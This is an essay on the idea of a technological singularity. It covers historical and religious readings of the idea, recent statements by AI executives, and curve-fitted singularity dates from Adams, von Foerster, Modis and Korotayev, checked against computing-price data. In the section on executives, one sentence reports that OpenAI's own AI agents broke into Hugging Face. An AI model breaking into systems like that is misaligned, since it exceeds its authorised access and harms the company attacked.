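Some writers think the great transformation has already taken place. The science-fiction author Terry Bisson uses the life of his mother, who was born in a small Kentucky town, as an example. The nearest city was an overnight trip by steamboat, and newspapers came once a week. She heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record. The telephone, Roosevelt on the radio, and television came later, as did a three-hour flight to her son's wedding in New York. Two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned her from Thailand.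 Bisson expects his own generation to die in the world it was born into. He thinks change has followed an S-curve that has already levelled off, and that what we mistake for a coming singularity is only the refinement of earlier inventions, with the Boeing 777 descending from the DC-3 and the iPod from the Victrola.

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post on his website, the statistician Cosma Shalizi identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and declares it "over by the close of 1918". He argues that the period had every feature people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but too unpredictably for even geniuses to extrapolate. Human life and thought changed in disorienting ways, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. Vast inhuman systems for processing information, which he identifies as the market and modern bureaucracy,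 arose and kept expanding. The economist Brad DeLong reprints the post and divides the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010.

David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) develops a similar idea at book length. Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, compares modern states and corporations to thinking machines. People built them to make life safer and easier, they can do things that no individual can, and nobody is sure of controlling them. Their design can also be copied. Runciman argues that Denmark and South Korea, which otherwise share little, must have something in common to be so prosperous. He says these artificial agents helped to cause explosive economic growth and more than double life expectancy, a change he calls "the First Singularity".

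The physicist Richard Jones argues that the industrial revolution was not a singularity, because the rate of change rose and then settled at a higher level, while in a singularity it would keep rising. He makes this argument in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues on political grounds that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable.

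Shalizi, however, judges a singularity by its effects. Kurzweil's 2005 definition is also based on effects, describing change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Industrialisation meets that description. It lacks only the superhuman intelligence that Vinge insisted on, and Shalizi and Runciman would both say that markets and states come closer to having such intelligence than we like to think.

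If they are right, the singularity is less special but also more believable, because a transformation on that scale has happened at least once. Runciman draws this conclusion himself, writing that "the Singularity is not singular", and he expects any second one to take place in a world still run by states and corporations. Much would then depend on who controls the machines. According to a Munich university's announcement of his lecture (TUM, 2024), he wants the checks that societies place on governments and companies to be adapted to AI.

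In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, AI Impacts describes a similar possibility in economic growth, following the economist Robin Hanson. If history is a series of separate "growth modes", each faster than the last, growth should be slower than a continuously accelerating curve predicts until a new and possibly much faster mode begins. We couldn't use the present trend to predict when that would happen.

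Bisson's version is the easiest to test against evidence, since he says the change is over. He was confident that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". By 2023, Runciman had described a program that produced a series of avocado-shaped chairs from a one-line request, and found the designs oddly more inventive than human ones.

### Change that outruns control

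The idea that people can have too much change doesn't require superhuman machines. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He was concerned with how fast change happens relative to people's capacity to absorb it.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, cites Toffler for the claim that culture, society and even nature are changing at breakneck speed. His explanation starts with competition, which rewards anyone who can do more with less. As methods improve, materials, energy and information move through society with less "friction". He compares this with a row of billiard balls. If the balls are soft clay, a hit on the first hardly reaches the second, but if they are hard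 and smooth, it may set a dozen moving. In a society with little friction, a local event affects many more people, who get in each other's way more often.

Heylighen then adds a second process. Institutions also evolve, and they reduce conflict by coordinating what people do. On Wikipedia, for example, strangers improve one another's sentences without a common plan. Better tools for sharing work speed up innovation, and innovation improves the tools. To put the feedback into mathematics, he borrows a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which N is population, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

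- dN/dt = a(bT − N)N, so population grows towards the limit bT that technology can support.
- dT/dt = cNT, so technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it and more technology to build on.

If population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt ≈ bc·T², which is hyperbolic growth. Heylighen reports that this model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. The model fails after that because people began to have smaller families.

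He suggests that the feedback has continued through better health and education rather than a larger population, and he puts the resulting "socio-technological singularity" at around 2040. He rightly doesn't want to place much weight on the date. The hyperbola was credible because of population figures, and he has replaced population with "human potential", which he admits is difficult to quantify.

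Heylighen's mechanism is more useful than his curve because it shows where he and Toffler disagree. Toffler worried that people could absorb only so much change. Heylighen expects society to get better at coordinating as its technology advances, until humanity and its machines form a "global brain". We can't now imagine how that brain would work, but the singularity he describes isn't necessarily beyond anyone's control.

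Kurzweil is closer to Heylighen than to Toffler on this. His 2005 definition adds that the change will transform the concepts people use to give meaning to their lives, including their ideas of death and business. Some accounts also say he claimed that progress will literally get out of our control. The origin of that claim is unclear, and it fits badly with his view that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up.

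David Sanford Horner, who writes on the ethics of computing, thinks the forecast itself is part of the danger to human control. In *Googling the Future*, he notes that Kurzweil says these things "will" happen, without even a cautious "may". Horner compares Kurzweil to Marx because both treat history as obeying a law, and people who believe in such a law may stop asking which technologies they want. He also calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent", which is far too strong, because a dated forecast can turn out right and people can hold its maker to it. But his worry about choice applies even if Kurzweil's dates are correct.

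### A secular religion

Others had compared the singularity to the Rapture before Kelly did. The Rapture is the moment when, some Christians believe, Jesus will take the faithful to heaven without their having to die. Believers in either event expect it soon and expect it to bring repaired bodies and immortality, though Kurzweil's readers have to live long enough to reach the singularity.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writing on robotics follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt present gives way to a perfect world and new bodies. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the essayist Megan O'Gieblyn finds strong echoes of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in the singularity, and possibly a direct historical link. Critics can also point to Kurzweil's own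 claims that the singularity is our "destiny" and that intelligence will spread from Earth and saturate the universe.

In Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, the journalist Annalee Newitz criticizes what the singularity promises. Newitz recalls a believer who said that potato chips would taste ecstatically good after it happened, and calls this a failure of imagination because powerful technologies create problems that nobody foresaw. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria evolved to resist it. Reformers expected factories to free the poor from heavy labour, but Engels found lives ruined by pollution and overcrowding. According to Newitz, a story of the future in which today's problems disappear and no new ones replace them is a story about heaven.

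This argument works well against the man with the potato chips but less well against Kurzweil. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil writes that each wave of progress will solve problems left by earlier ones and "also introduce new perils". In his 2005 definition, he calls the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian. He can still sound like Newitz's believer, though. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 book chapter, quotes him predicting that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music, and will live as long as they want.

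Kurzweil was asked in a documentary whether God exists and answered, "Not yet," which Fisher and Severini find coy. He replies seriously in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he grants similarities with religious hopes but says he came to the subject for the practical reason that he wanted to time his inventions to the technology that would be available. That is plausible, given his career. The origin of a belief also doesn't decide whether it is true, and a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still come true. The religious reading may well explain why people find the singularity attractive, but it gives no reason to expect the price of computing to stop falling.

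### What AI executives mean by it

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He gives the phrase a partly literal basis. He says that scientists already use AI to do AI research faster, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also imagines a decade of research done in a year or a month. Fortune (2025) described the event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself", a more definite claim than Altman's.

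Most of Altman's essay describes people getting used to change rather than a rupture. They are amazed at first and then expect more, so that "wonders become routine". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". He also writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly makes the same observation but concludes that the singularity never comes, while Altman concludes that it is already under way. We can't tell from the shape of the curve which of them is right.

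Elon Musk uses the word with less qualification. LaPresse (2026) reports that in January he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, like an event horizon. Ma (2026) reports that a month later Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in Moltbook, a site where AI programs post messages to one another. These are worded as literal claims that an event has occurred, but Musk doesn't give a measurement that would confirm them. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, by 2025. When it didn't arrive, he moved the date to 2026, and he then declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity".

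Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity is still to come. But in an interview with Semafor a few hours later, he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he linked the phrase to a forecast that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, leaving society little time to prepare. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June, he said that in ten years we will realise where we had been standing, and called for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace. Within about a month, he had used the phrase to describe a future event, the present, something we will recognise only in hindsight, and a problem of control.

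By July 2026, Altman thought the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes an expert who disagreed that a recent security breach proved it. In that breach, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It is hard to see what would prove that the singularity has arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that nobody knows what the word means and that Altman's 2025 essay never defines it. He also thinks outlandish claims have become part of a chief executive's job. That is a reason to discount what executives say, though Hassabis's request for faster regulation is harder to explain as salesmanship.

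### Could the metaphor be wrong?

Marcus's complaint applies to the metaphor in general, because no experience could count against the claim it makes. Years that seem strange would confirm the singularity, and years that seem ordinary would still fit it, since Kelly and Altman say that great changes feel ordinary from inside.

A flexible meaning is also convenient for forecasters whose predicted date has passed. Musk, for example, went from forecasting AGI by 2025 to saying that the singularity has already begun. Kurzweil has kept his two main dates for decades, although his remark in 2024 that he uses the term as a metaphor would let him explain away a missed date in 2045. When his other forecasts fail, he tends to make new ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. That forecast was wrong, and he now speaks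 of reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year.

Jones's deeper complaint is about borrowing from physics, where, he says, an infinity often means that a theory has left something out. In Jones's own field, the physicist Sam Edwards described long-chain molecules as threads that wiggle at every scale, however small. This description worked very well, but it also gave infinite answers, because it ignored the fact that real molecules consist of atoms and stop wiggling at that size. By the same logic, a growth curve that goes to infinity should make us look for whatever the curve ignores. The equations in Heylighen's population model, for example, pointed to an infinite number of people because they left out the possibility that parents might choose to have fewer children.

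The word "singularity" doesn't make a claim about society any more scientific, but the metaphor can still be useful if its users turn it into a statement that evidence could contradict. The best candidate draws on Toffler's ratio and says that change now arrives faster than people and institutions can respond to it, and that the gap is growing. The table shows how the other readings can also be made testable.

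| What the metaphor stands for | The claim in testable form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of foresight | Forecasts fail at shorter and shorter range | Ten-year forecasts do as well as they used to |
| A past event | The greatest change in daily life is behind us | Later generations see equal or greater change |
| Change beyond control | Change outpaces the response to it | Responses speed up as much as change does |
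| A secular religion | Believers keep their faith whatever happens | Believers give up their dates when the trends fail |

No such test would settle all of the disagreement. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mainly about history. They divide participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and find that both positions depend on answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology tends to speed up, advance steadily or stagnate. In their account, the answer to the last question depends on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. If they do, the result is the world Kurzweil predicts, and if the bottlenecks prevail, technology stagnates.

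Two well-informed people can accept the same chart of computing prices and still disagree because they assume different patterns of growth. Kurzweil sees the industrial revolution as one stretch of a single accelerating curve, Jones as a jump to a higher speed, and Bisson as the steep middle of an S-curve. Their expectations for this century follow largely from these assumptions. Skeptics' forecasts also depend on the curve they choose. The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth follows S-curves, so he predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at around 92% today.

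The two authors go too far in saying that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Economists can measure whether new ideas cost more to find than they used to, and the authors cite economists who do. Their strongest point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. Companies and governments that expect a singularity have a reason to race towards it, which leaves everyone else less time to respond. A literal forecast can therefore help cause the loss of control that the metaphor describes, whether or not the forecast is right.

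Altman notes that most people are used to AI after some initial shock, but people can also get used to things they have no power over, such as traffic noise. A test of whether people can still respond to change should therefore look for effective action, such as retraining for a new job or passing a law that works. Fast change alone doesn't show that people have failed to respond. If a law takes five years to pass and the technology doubles in power every year, the technology will be 32 times more powerful when the law takes effect, but the law may still do its job. A speed limit written for the Model T works for an electric car, while a rule that names a particular chip may be useless by the time it takes effect.

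## Singularity dates fitted to historical curves, from Henry Adams to Kurzweil

A singularity date derived from the historical record, without anyone choosing a threshold, would be strong evidence for the literal reading. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of how much computing power counts as a singularity. Other people have tried to derive a date directly from history, the first of them a century before *The Singularity Is Near*.

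### Henry Adams and the shrinking phases

Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended the law to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as a body in motion. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

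Adams's coal law couldn't give him a date, because steady doubling is exponential and never turns vertical. He got one from a second rule, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), where he supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He put the mechanical phase at 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, until 1921, when thought would reach its limit. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the next two would last 20 and 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit around 2025. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, lists both dates and thinks this was the earliest attempt to calculate a singularity from human history.

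Adams's rule that each phase lasts the square root of the one before gives different results in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so counting in months gives an electric phase of five years instead of seventeen. The rule also doesn't lead to a singularity. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on towards 1, so every phase lasts more than a year and the series has no end. Adams reached an end because he stopped at the ethereal phase.

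In 1909, Henry Adams set his first date only twelve years ahead. He found that history had been speeding up towards roughly his own time, and people looking back from 2000 would likewise find it speeding up towards theirs.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Population suits this exercise better than phases of thought, because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data.

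Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three engineers argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a two-person game against nature, and a larger coalition plays it better. So the growth rate per person should rise with the number of people. If N is the population, t the year, and a and k constants, then

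dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k).

When k is 1, this is the hyperbolic case, in which growth is proportional to the square of size. They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that k was 0.99, give or take 0.009:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

On von Foerster's curve, the population doubles in about half the time that remains before it becomes infinite, late in 2026. The typical error was about 7%. The date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It is von Foerster's birthday, according to Sözcü's *Bilim insanlarının 66 yıl önceki tahmini tutarsa 12 gün sonra kıyamet kopacak* (2026), a Turkish news report whose headline put the date twelve days away.

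Estimates from the equation would have converged on a fixed date over a thousand years, which ought to impress a sceptic. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the population figures available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. In Kevin Kelly's account, by contrast, the singularity recedes like a mirage as one approaches it.

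The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The formula tracked world population well for a generation after its publication. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to a 2010 conference abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society, the population was still slightly ahead of the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to its doomsday date, but by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

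Accounts of when the trend broke differ by about twenty years because they describe two stages of the same change. Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s, while IBTimes UK puts it around 1993. The formula implies annual growth of 1.5% in 1960, 2% by 1977 and 5% by 2007. Actual growth was about 2% for much of the 1960s, which put the population ahead of the curve, but the rate then stopped rising and began to fall. The population took another two decades to drop below the curve, so the total alone would not have shown the break until then.

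The loop between population and technology broke when people began to have fewer children than they could feed, a change demographers call the demographic transition. In his essay *1960* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out that the loop would have broken eventually anyway, because women can bear only so many children, however much food they have.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, and most countries needed no such mechanism. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that only China imposed birth control nationwide by law. Elsewhere, he argues, rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than raise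 more children.

In November 2026, the predicted date of doomsday, the world had about 8.3 billion people. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

Hardly anyone had expected an infinite population, and defenders of such curves say that predicting one was never the aim. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes the view of Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Korotayev reads the population equation in the same way. In a sense he is right, since growth has to leave a hyperbola before the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and population growth did, some fifty years early. But if a singularity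 in 2026 is compatible with a turning point around 1970, the date is only the latest time by which growth must change, and is of very little use for predicting when it will.

Alexander applies the lesson to the economy. World output also grew hyperbolically for most of history, and by his reading an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have extended the trend to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, the doubling time stopped shrinking. He again attributes the change to population, because the economy had switched from making people to making machines, and "tractors can't invent things". He calls the argument very speculative, and it relies on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye, but it explains why both curves departed from hyperbolic growth at about the same time.

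It also suggests how the old pattern could return. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers again, restoring the feedback loop without anyone having more children. In Kendiukhov's model of this idea, AI improves exponentially while human engineers design it. Once it is as capable as its engineers, it takes over the design work, and growth becomes hyperbolic. In his purely illustrative example, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, reaching parity after ten years and the singularity about two years later. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence instead, the model never reaches infinity.

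Kendiukhov also concedes that we can't tell from today's growth which version is correct, since both predict the same exponential until the machines take over. A historical curve therefore can't support the literal forecast beyond that point, and the case for a new hyperbola has to rest on evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

### How to draw a straight line through history

Kurzweil's milestone chart covers much more than population. For each event, such as the invention of writing, it plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of a few decades.

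The events Kurzweil used came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected 302 of them from timelines in sources that included Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Modis sorted the events into logarithmic time intervals, looked for clusters, and treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and used the other 27.

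Some of the straightness comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose each milestone is twice as old as the next, so that they fall 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gap after each is then half its age, and on logarithmic scales a gap that is always half the age makes a perfectly straight line. In general, if each event is r times as old as the next, an event T years old has a gap of

T·(1 − 1/r).

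The line is straight for any constant ratio r, whatever the events are, and it looks nearly straight even if r varies. Except for the last pair, each milestone in Modis's list is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as its successor, so the gap between them is between a third and three quarters of the older one's age. On a chart that spans eight powers of ten, this large variation looks like a little scatter around a line.

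The chart shows that the compilers spread their milestones fairly evenly over logarithmic time. This could be because history speeds up, or because people remember recent events in more detail. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the biologist PZ Myers have both raised the second possibility as an objection to charts of this kind. Modis makes the same point against his own data in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Fewer events stand out the further back we look, and he thinks this alone would produce the pattern. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was.

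Much in the list supports the objection. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which together took well over a hundred million years. The twentieth century has three milestones. The list also includes the origin of the orangutan, presumably because orangutans are closely related to the humans who compiled it.

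Kurzweil defends the pattern by arguing that it appears in fifteen independent lists. Modis (2006) disputes the count in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book. One of Modis's own fourteen lists came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both the dates and the guesses. One of those twelve was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil reached fifteen by adding a list from a later article by Modis, but that list was an average of thirteen of the others.

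Even fifteen independent lists would only partly answer the objection. Combining lists cancels out the compilers' individual biases, such as a biologist's emphasis on eukaryotes, but not any bias they share from living in the late twentieth century. Lists compiled in other centuries would be a better control. Adams provides a rough one, and the acceleration he projected reached its limit in 1921.

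I would be a mistake to conclude that the acceleration is entirely imaginary.

Life was mostly single-celled for its first three billion years, and any sensible list of major events would show fewer per century in that period than in the last ten thousand years. But the chart can't separate real acceleration from the tendency to remember less about older events, so it can't measure how fast history has sped up, which is necessary for predicting a date for the singularity.

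Kevin Drum's extension of the line to the present day shows how little the chart constrains the future. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's argument about computers and objected only to the chart. When he extended the line, it implied that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by 2005. But if the gap between events is always a similar fraction of their age, events a month old must be a week or two apart in any year, so Drum would have got the same answer in 1905.

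Besides calling the extension invalid, Kurzweil told Drum by email that a logarithmic time axis can't run into the future at all, which is correct. He pointed instead to another chart, with time on an ordinary axis, showing how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones. The milestones themselves could also be replotted on an ordinary time axis, and Korotayev later did so.

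### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev, whose population model Heylighen borrowed, turned each gap upside down. A gap of 100 years between milestones becomes a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the curve that best fits these rates over time and found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t).

The fitted curve is a hyperbola with a true mathematical singularity in 2029, and its R² is 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Korotayev is amused that Kurzweil correctly explains mathematical singularities on pages 22 and 23 of his book, with a drawing of the curve, without noticing that he had printed its mirror image on page 18.

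Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, which is correct with respect to the number of milestones if each gap between them is about half as long as the one before. With respect to time, the rate rises hyperbolically, because the milestones come closer together. A forecast needs a curve in time, so Korotayev's description is the relevant one. Kurzweil's denial that his trends lead to a mathematical singularity is correct for his formula for computing but not for his milestones.

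The formula gives these rates:

| Year | Milestones per year | One milestone every |
|---|---|---|
| 1829 | 0.010 | 97 years |
| 2000 | 0.071 | 14 years |
| 2024 | 0.41 | 2.4 years |
| 2028 | 2.05 | 6 months |

Between 2000 and 2028, they add up to about seven events on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Korotayev had serious doubts about such lists until a second one, compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, changed his mind. He still has many complaints about how the compilers chose and dated the events. Panov listed the origin of life and nineteen "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. Their sources did not overlap, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only one event has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same curve, 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with an equally good fit. Von Foerster's population equation has the same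 form and the same date, 2027.

The agreement is less surprising than it looks. Milestones over the same span of time whose ages shrink by random factors between 1.5 and 4 would give an R² of about 0.998. The constant is near 2 because each milestone is roughly twice as old as the next. Two compilers who spread their events evenly over logarithmic time will get nearly the same curve even if they disagree about every event.

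The dates depend on a handful of recent events, because moving the singularity by a century barely changes the fit for anything older than a few thousand years. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s. Modis's later milestone is the internet and the human genome, and Panov's is the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov's final gap of 41 years, multiplied by his constant of 1.886 and added to 1950, gives 2027. In Modis's list, the same calculation gives 2032 from the gap after the industrial revolution, 2003 from the gap after 1900, and 2042 from the gap after 1950. The fitted date of 2029 is a compromise between them.

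Other methods move the date further. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had obtained 1981 from a similar series. Korotayev warns against taking the match between the dates too seriously and says it involves a high degree of coincidence.

Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity in 2029 either, because the population curve followed the same equation and turned towards an S-curve decades before its singularity. He thinks the link between the two curves is more than an analogy. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that in human history the population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of major change was therefore roughly proportional to population. Once population stopped growing hyperbolically,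 the rate of change should have done so too, and Korotayev believes that a long slowdown began in the early 1970s.

Fomin's calculation relies on Panov's list and has the same weaknesses, so it can't prove that more people produce more innovations. But the idea is plausible without it, and Alexander reaches the same conclusion without using milestones. Anyone who accepts Korotayev's curve as evidence of a law has to explain why that law should hold until 2029 when the best-measured part of it failed fifty years ago.

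### Modis and the overdue milestones

Modis thinks his data suggest a slowdown, and he was the first to say so. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each introduces is inversely proportional to the gap that follows. This change has risen steeply throughout history when plotted against milestone number. An exponential fits the rise, but so does the early part of a bell-shaped curve, which is the shape of an S-curve's growth rate.

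The two curves agree about the past and differ greatly about what comes next:

| Milestone | Date on the S-curve | Date on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

If milestones had followed the exponential curve, they would have come every six days by 2022, and an infinite amount of change would have followed within a year. Modis argued in 2012 that milestones were already overdue, since no obvious candidate had appeared for 2009. He didn't accept that we might have failed to notice one, because the importance of the internet was clear while it was spreading, and that of nuclear energy was clear before anyone had built a reactor.

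The exponential has failed, because 2022 and 2023 passed without infinite change. Modis put the uncertainty in that date at twenty years or more, but this margin does little to save the forecast. Refitting the curve today with no new milestones would give a later date, and repeated refitting could postpone the date indefinitely.

Modis admits that the S-curve fits only a little better than the exponential and calls this a weak argument for it. In his 2006 review he estimated the date of the next milestone in two ways and got 2008 and 2033, which he described as good agreement given how crude the methods were. His S-curve is steepest in the 1990s, about 15 billion years after the Big Bang, and because the curve is symmetrical, he infers that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go. That would place the midpoint of cosmic history within Modis's own career, which would be a remarkable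 coincidence.

Modis's main principle is that all natural growth follows S-curves, so every exponential must level off. He supports it with cumulative US oil production, which grew exponentially until about 1951 and then fell below that curve. But forecasters can't use the principle alone to work out when a curve will bend. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion, which the United Nations now expects the world to exceed. When he fitted another to the whole period since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700. He doesn't consider the larger figure impossible. The ceiling depends on where the data start, so forecasts from S-curves are no more reliable than forecasts from exponentials.

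The curves also don't show what the next milestone will be. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one of the contributors to Modis's data, added two future events to his own list: human activities would devastate species and the environment, and humans would disappear. Either event would fit Kurzweil's chart as well as a superhuman machine would.

Many people would now name the large language models that came into wide use at the end of 2022 as the next milestone, thirteen years after the date predicted by the exponential and eleven years before the date predicted by the S-curve. Their effects over the coming decades will determine whether they belong on a list with writing and the steam engine, and people who have just lived through their arrival are badly placed to judge.

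## Did computing power follow Kurzweil's curve?

Computing power is easier to track than historical change because a chip's price and speed can be measured, while the importance of an event such as the invention of writing is a matter of judgment. Computing power is also the subject of Kurzweil's most exact forecast, a formula in his 2001 essay for how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy. The formula gives about 10^12 for the start of 2010, 10^15 for 2020 and 10^17 for 2026.

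The forecast did well for about ten years. Late in 2010, Nvidia launched the GTX 580, a $499 graphics card that could do about 1.6 trillion calculations per second. That is about 3 × 10^12 calculations per second for $1,000, slightly ahead of Kurzweil's curve. By 2020, graphics cards had fallen far behind the curve. Nvidia's RTX 3080 offered about 4 × 10^13 for $1,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the formula gives for the start of that year.

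### What $1,000 buys now

The research institute Epoch AI estimates what buyers pay for AI chips and how much computing they get. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and neural networks run well on surprisingly short ones. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Epoch therefore counts "bit-operations", the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second.

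Dividing by the length of the numbers in bits gives the highest speed that $1,000 could buy at each precision. Real speeds at 32 bits are lower because designers optimise these chips for short numbers.

| Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall against the formula | Year the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.4 × 10^13 | 2,500 times | 2015 |
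| 16 bits | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,300 times | 2016 |
| 8 bits | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 times | 2017 |
| 4 bits | 3.5 × 10^14 | 310 times | 2018 |

The hardware is therefore between seven and eleven years late. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would nearly halve the shortfall, but Epoch prices only the chip or its module, while Kurzweil priced whole computers. Epoch also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

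Some buyers do better than the average. Google gets about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000 from its own TPU v6e chip, but that is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin. Gaming cards cost even less per calculation. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070, a $549 card from 2025, at 988 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Even at that figure, which assumes the card can skip half of the calculations, $1,000 buys about a sixtieth of what the formula gives.

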